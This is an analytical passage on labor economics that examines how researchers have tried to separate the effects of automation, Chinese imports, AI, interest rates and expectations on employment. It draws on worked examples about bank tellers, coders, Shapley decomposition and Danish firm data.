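The comparison of places mattered because American manufacturing had lost so many jobs after 2000. Many analysts blamed automation. That seemed reasonable because manufacturing output had kept growing about as fast as the rest of the economy, which suggested that factories were producing more with fewer people.

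Susan Houseman challenged this in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). She found that one fairly small industry, computers and electronic products, accounted for most of manufacturing's apparent strength. Statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a factory makes 1,000 computers one year and 1,000 twice as powerful the next, its measured output may roughly double. Output per worker then doubles too, though no machine has replaced anyone. Without this industry, growth in manufacturing output and productivity was much weaker, and there was no obvious sign that productivity had caused the job losses.

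A similar measurement problem could affect the white-collar gap. Office industries have lost jobs while their output has risen, but part of that output is software, whose quality is hard to measure. Higher measured output per worker therefore isn't enough to show that software has replaced workers.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that direct competition from Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment by about 560,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011, roughly 10% of the sector's total loss. After adding losses at suppliers and in the surrounding local economies, they estimated a total of 2.0 to 2.4 million lost jobs, many of them outside manufacturing. The larger estimate depends on more assumptions, because import records don't show losses such as a job at a local restaurant.

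Houseman's review found good evidence that trade had contributed significantly to the collapse in manufacturing employment and little evidence that automation had. But Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that places more exposed to industrial robots lost jobs and pay relative to less exposed places. Most economists now accept that Chinese competition did serious and lasting damage to particular places, which few of them had expected in the 1990s. They still disagree about how much of the national decline it explains.

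### Bank tellers and cash machines

The number of American bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), even though banks installed cash machines that do much of what tellers used to do. The example became popular with people who doubt that technology destroys jobs.

Bessen gave the standard explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cash machines let banks run a branch with fewer tellers, so each branch cost less and banks opened more of them. The average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to about 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Urban branches therefore employed about 93% as many tellers in total in 2004 as in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

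Crane and Soto applied their industry-based baseline to tellers, using census data from 1980 to 2012. Teller employment was roughly flat, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce. It therefore fell far behind overall banking employment, as one would expect if a machine were replacing tellers' labor.

The number of teller jobs lost to cash machines is harder to determine, because the machines also helped banking grow. Suppose a bank has 100 branches, each with 20 tellers and 10 other staff. It installs cash machines, cuts each branch to 13 tellers and expands to 140 branches. It now has 1,820 tellers instead of 2,000, while its other staff have grown by 40%, from 1,000 to 1,400. Applying the same growth rate to tellers gives an industry-based baseline of 2,800, and so a shortfall of 980.

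But that baseline assumes the bank would have opened 40 new branches without cash machines. The true loss depends on how many it would have opened:

| Branches the bank would have had without cash machines | Tellers without cash machines | Teller jobs lost to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2,800 | 980 |
| 120 | 2,400 | 580 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 180 |
| 91 | 1,820 | 0 |

All four rows end with the same 1,820 tellers. Changes in banking regulation also encouraged new branches, as Crane and Soto note, so some of the expansion would have happened anyway. That makes the last two rows unlikely, but the evidence doesn't show which row is right.

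Bessen's findings are therefore compatible with Crane and Soto's. Bessen asked whether the number of tellers fell, while Crane and Soto asked whether it kept up with the rest of banking. Neither estimated how many tellers there would have been without cash machines. The argument over software developers involves the same confusion.

The favorable outcome was also temporary. Teller employment has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Someone looking at the figures in 2005 would have concluded that tellers had survived automation. They had survived cash machines, but that was a poor guide to how online and mobile banking would affect them.

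### What changed economists' minds, and how long it took

The dates below are approximate, because opinion rarely moves in a single year.

| Dispute | Starting point | Evidence that moved opinion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of computer users | Krueger's working paper, 1991 | The same regression run on pencils, 1997 | 6 |
| Skill-biased technical change | Leading studies of the early 1990s | Inequality that stabilized as computers spread, 2002 | 10 |
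| Job polarization | The theory of routine work, 2003 | Job growth in the 2000s, which Autor acknowledged in 2014 | 11 |
| Lost manufacturing jobs | The collapse that began in 2000 | Comparisons of local labor markets, 2013 | 13 |
| Bank tellers | Bessen's and Autor's accounts, 2015 | Comparison with the growth of banking, 2026 | 11 |

The pencil test was the quickest because DiNardo and Pischke could use existing German surveys and only had to ask a question whose answer everyone already knew. Researchers studying AI have run similar checks within four years of ChatGPT's release, such as Crane and Soto's test on low-exposure jobs.

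The arguments about timing took about a decade because data could not distinguish the two explanations until their predictions differed. Computer use and inequality both rose in the 1980s, so data from that decade could not settle the question. The 1990s provided a test, because inequality stopped rising while computers kept spreading. Similarly, interest rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023 and have diverged only since then.

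Researchers also could not settle the dispute over manufacturing jobs until they had good data on a cause that hit some places much harder than others. When Autor and colleagues circulated a first version of their comparison of trade and technology in 2013, the worst of the factory losses were over, and workers had been living with them for years.

Dividing a national total into percentages was the method that changed the fewest minds. Feenstra and Hanson were careful and reported how much their results changed when they altered an assumption, but readers who favored trade or technology as the explanation could each find an estimate that suited them. None of these disputes ended with agreement on the share due to each cause.

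## Can the total shortfall be divided among its causes?

Dividing the reported shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs among AI, interest rates, overhiring and offshoring is even harder than dividing up the manufacturing pay gap that Feenstra and Hanson studied. Most estimates of AI's effect compare one group of workers with another, so they don't give a number for the whole economy. The causes may also overlap.

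### From a relative effect to a total

Suppose AI changes employment in each occupation by a percentage that depends on the occupation's exposure score, x:

effect of AI on an occupation = A + B × x

A is whatever AI does to every occupation alike. It would be positive if cheaper services left customers with more money to spend on everything else, and negative if companies of all kinds cut hiring to pay for software. B is the extra effect of each unit of exposure. A comparison of more and less exposed occupations gives B, but A is the same on both sides and cancels out. The effect on total employment needs both:

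total effect = A + B × average exposure

If A is zero, B is −10% and average exposure is 0.3, AI has reduced employment by 3%. On 159 million American jobs, that is about 4.8 million. If A is instead +3%, AI has not changed total employment, and if A is −1%, AI has reduced employment by about 6.4 million jobs. The comparison between occupations is the same in all three cases.

Economists call A the "missing intercept", and estimating it takes a model of how firms and customers respond to cheaper production. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to study AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Demand for labor fell in the tasks most exposed to AI, and the model separates this direct substitution from indirect effects, such as workers spending more time on tasks that AI can't do. The estimate depends on the model, and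 most of the data predate ChatGPT.

People who miss out on one job may take another. The Danish central bank saw no clear evidence that weaker hiring at firms that adopted AI had affected national employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggested that the people those firms would have hired had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

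That may well be right, but the national figures are weak evidence for it because the AI adopters that are shrinking employ too few people to noticeably affect them. Bonin and colleagues gave better evidence in the June version of the study, where they reported that employment at firms that never adopted AI had developed well.

### Two estimates of about half a million jobs

Crane and Soto turned their estimate for coders, a slowdown of about 3 points a year relative to the growth of coders' industries, into a number of jobs. They started with the 158 million jobs in the country in November 2022. Coders held about 3.7% of them, or roughly 5.8 million. Taking off 3% a year for three years gives:

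5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.29 million

Without the slowdown, there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs. The statistical margin of error on the yearly slowdown is about 2.0 to 4.5 points, or roughly 330,000 to 740,000 jobs. If the slowdown was only 1 point a year, the low end of what the evidence allows, the shortfall is about 170,000 jobs.

They then did a similar sum with an early version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which had found a 12% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Private employers had about 130 million workers, of whom about 7.6% were aged 22 to 25. If two fifths of these young people were in the most exposed occupations:

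130 million × 0.076 × 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 475,000

Crane and Soto write "quartiles" where the sum requires fifths. With two quarters of the young workers, the answer would be about 590,000.

The similarity of the two results does little to confirm them. One counts coders of every age and the other counts young people in all kinds of exposed work, so they overlap only for coders under 26. If both were right, the combined number would be well above 500,000.

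The second sum also depends heavily on what happened in the less exposed jobs. In the latest payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put 57% of young workers in the two most exposed fifths. Young workers there now hold 21 fewer jobs for every 100 they held in November 2022 than if their employment had kept pace with the rest. Across the whole private sector, that would be about 1.2 million missing jobs. But if AI only moved young people from exposed jobs into others, exposed jobs are about 500,000 short, the others have gained as many, and the total loss is zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending their figures to the whole economy.

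Crane and Soto do not interpret either number as a count of jobs eliminated by AI. Many of the missing coders will have found work in other occupations, some of it well paid and a good match, so the shortfall does not imply 500,000 extra unemployed programmers. The content of jobs may also be changing. Someone who would once have become a coder may now be a manager who writes code with AI. That person still uses the skill but does not appear as a coder in the statistics.

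Crane and Soto's estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive. In standard economic models, higher productivity benefits the average worker through cheaper goods and usually more demand for labor, even if the people who lose their jobs earn less for years. Crane and Soto did check one direct source of new coding jobs, the AI industry itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had fewer than 15,000 employees, and even six times that number would be less than 2% of American coders.

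AI doesn't necessarily explain a third of the white-collar gap, because the 500,000 and the 1.5 million measure different things. The white-collar gap concerns the size of certain industries, and many coders work outside them, for aircraft makers, drug companies and government agencies. A bank that hires an accountant instead of a coder adds to the coder shortfall but not to the white-collar gap. The coder estimate also takes the size of each industry as given, so it can't explain why office industries as a whole stopped growing.

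### When two causes overlap

Even an analyst who knew how much each cause would reduce hiring on its own might be unable to divide the shortfall among them. Suppose a company would normally hire 100 people a year. AI alone would reduce that by 4, and higher interest rates alone would reduce it by 6. With both, the company hires 92, so the shortfall is 8, although the separate effects add up to 10.

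The effects don't add up because the two causes partly affect the same posts. The company would have cut two of the eight only because of AI and four only because of interest rates. It would have cut the remaining two for either reason, perhaps because they were junior posts that barely paid for their own training. How many posts AI gets depends on which cause the analyst introduces first:

| Order | Due to AI | Due to interest rates | Total |
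|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then interest rates | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Interest rates first, then AI | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Average of the two orders | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why this quarter's forecast of loan losses differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that changing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference, but the amount attributed to each input can vary materially with the order in which they are changed.

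The bottom row of the table uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. It averages a cause's contribution over every possible order. With two causes, that is:

AI's share = ½ × 4 + ½ × (8 − 6) = 3

The method's shares always add up to the total, don't depend on the order in which the causes are considered, and are equal for causes that contribute equally. Those are good reasons to use it to divide a bill.

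But the company would not hire three more people in any of the situations described. Without AI, but with the same rise in interest rates, it would have hired 94 people instead of 92, so AI's effect, compared with an otherwise identical world, is 2. By the same definition, the effect of interest rates is 4. A central bank that wanted to know how many posts lower rates would restore should therefore use 4, not the Shapley share of 5. The remaining two posts would return only if both causes went away.

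Two causes can also strengthen each other, as in the earlier example where AI made it easier to offshore work. That company was 25 hires short, and removing either cause alone would have restored 20. The Shapley method attributes 12.5 missing hires to each cause, which understates how many hires removing either one would have restored.

The shares also depend on the analyst's list of causes. Suppose higher interest rates had made bank loans expensive and investors' money scarce, and either effect alone would have cut the same six posts. An analyst who lists these as separate causes has six orders to average instead of two, and AI's share drops from 3 to about 2.7, although the company has made the same decisions. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) reports the same kind of instability in real data, where the Shapley share for a person's sex changed depending on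 whether education was also on the list.

The shares also depend on the choice of reference value, as in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022), which uses the method to explain changes in a measured outcome. For interest rates, the reference could be the near-zero level of 2021 or the roughly 2.4% of early 2019. The increase to more than 5% is nearly twice as large when measured from the 2021 level, so using that level attributes more of the shortfall to interest rates.

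The calculation is difficult in practice because it requires the number of jobs under every combination of causes. AI, interest rates, overhiring and offshoring can combine in 16 ways, and economists can observe only the one in which all four happened. They would have to simulate the other 15 with a model of the economy. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proposes using Shapley shares to summarize simulations like these, but the shares can be no more reliable than the simulations.

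Averaging also doesn't help when the difficulty is confounding. Lambert and Schindler's estimate of AI's effect on the junior share of hires fell from 1.34 points to 0.41 when they accounted for remote work, and the average of the two is about 0.9. The estimate changed because the same occupations are exposed to both AI and remote work, not because their effects interact. If AI had done nothing, the average would still attribute an effect to it.

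Reporting the overlap separately is more informative. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this for a related question, why the average AI exposure of job postings has changed since 2021. It gives one figure for postings shifting between groups, one for exposure changing within groups, and one for both happening together. For the company above, the equivalent would be 2 posts due to AI only, 4 due to interest rates only, and 2 that either one alone would have cut.

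### What a quarter means in the Danish figures

The Danish study comes closest to measuring how the shortfall divides among its causes. In their June presentation, Bonin and colleagues first defined an industry's AI exposure as the share of its January 2023 jobs at firms that adopted AI that year. Employment then fell further below its earlier trend in more exposed industries than in less exposed ones. In the September paper, they attribute only about a quarter of that difference to adoption.

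Suppose half the jobs in an exposed industry are at firms that adopt AI. Employment ends up 10% below its earlier trend at those firms and 6% below at the industry's other firms, so the industry as a whole is 8% short. In a second industry, no firm adopts AI and employment stays on trend, so the difference between the industries is 8 points. Adopters did 4 points worse than the other firms in their industry and have half the jobs, so adoption accounts for 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 points come from a decline that all firms in the exposed industry shared.

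In the Danish data, about three quarters of the difference arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. This is good evidence against blaming AI for everything that happens in an AI-heavy industry. An American analyst who attributed the whole difference between finance and construction to AI could be making a similar mistake, though the proportion may not be the same in the United States.

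AI's share of the decline could be smaller or larger than a quarter. Bonin and colleagues call the decomposition exact, meaning that the parts add up, but they don't claim that adoption caused the adopters' part. AI's share is less than a quarter if the firms that bought AI were already slowing down. It is more than a quarter if AI also hurt the other firms, for example because those firms lost customers to adopters or stopped hiring while they waited to see what AI could do.

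Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found no clear evidence in Europe or the United States that industries' AI adoption is associated with changes in employment. Any such association would also be hard to attribute to AI in particular. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 across American sectors between the share of firms using AI and the use of cloud computing. Cloud use therefore statistically accounts for about 85% of the variation in AI use between sectors, so lower hiring in AI-heavy sectors may be an effect of digital technology in general.

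### Does a hiring freeze in expectation of AI count?

Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Crane and Soto point out that this is to be expected when hiring and firing are both expensive. A firm that thinks it will need fewer people in two years may keep its current staff and hire nobody, even before AI has made anyone more productive.

The junior analyst from the discussion of interest rates costs $20,000 to train and is worth about $20,900 to the firm at an interest rate of 2%. If its managers think there is a one-in-ten chance that software will take over the job after two years, the analyst's expected value falls to about $19,900, less than the cost of training. The firm then leaves the post empty, even if the software turns out never to work. An interest rate of 7% would also have stopped the hire, so this is another post that either cause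 alone would have left empty.

By the definition used so far, the freeze is an effect of AI, just as a layoff made in anticipation of AI is. Someone who wants to know how much work AI is doing today could reasonably leave the freeze out. Suppose a company leaves 50 posts empty. AI already does the work of 10, managers expect it to do the work of another 25, and higher interest rates account for the other 15. AI's effect is 35 posts if expectations count and 10 if they don't. Either figure is defensible, but an analyst who chooses 10 shouldn't attribute the 25 excluded posts to interest rates.

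Methods differ in whether they include the effect of employers' expectations about AI, and researchers do not always make this explicit. Comparisons of more and less exposed occupations include it, because employers expect most from AI in the exposed jobs. Comparisons of adopters with other firms leave much of it out, because a firm that is still waiting to adopt AI counts as a non-adopter. Calculations based on the working time AI saves leave it out completely. A study that finds a large gap between occupations and another that finds little time saved could therefore both be right.

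There is little direct evidence on how common such freezes are. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected a 0.7% cut in employment over three years, which would be about 1.1 million jobs if it applied to the whole United States. Some may already be leaving posts empty in preparation, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment so far, so such freezes are probably not widespread.

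Whether to count the 25 posts also matters less as time passes. If AI turns out to do the work, the posts would have disappeared anyway, and the managers' expectations only brought the loss forward. If it doesn't, the company will have to fill them after all, though probably with different people, since those who were looking for a first job in 2024 will by then be competing with newer graduates.
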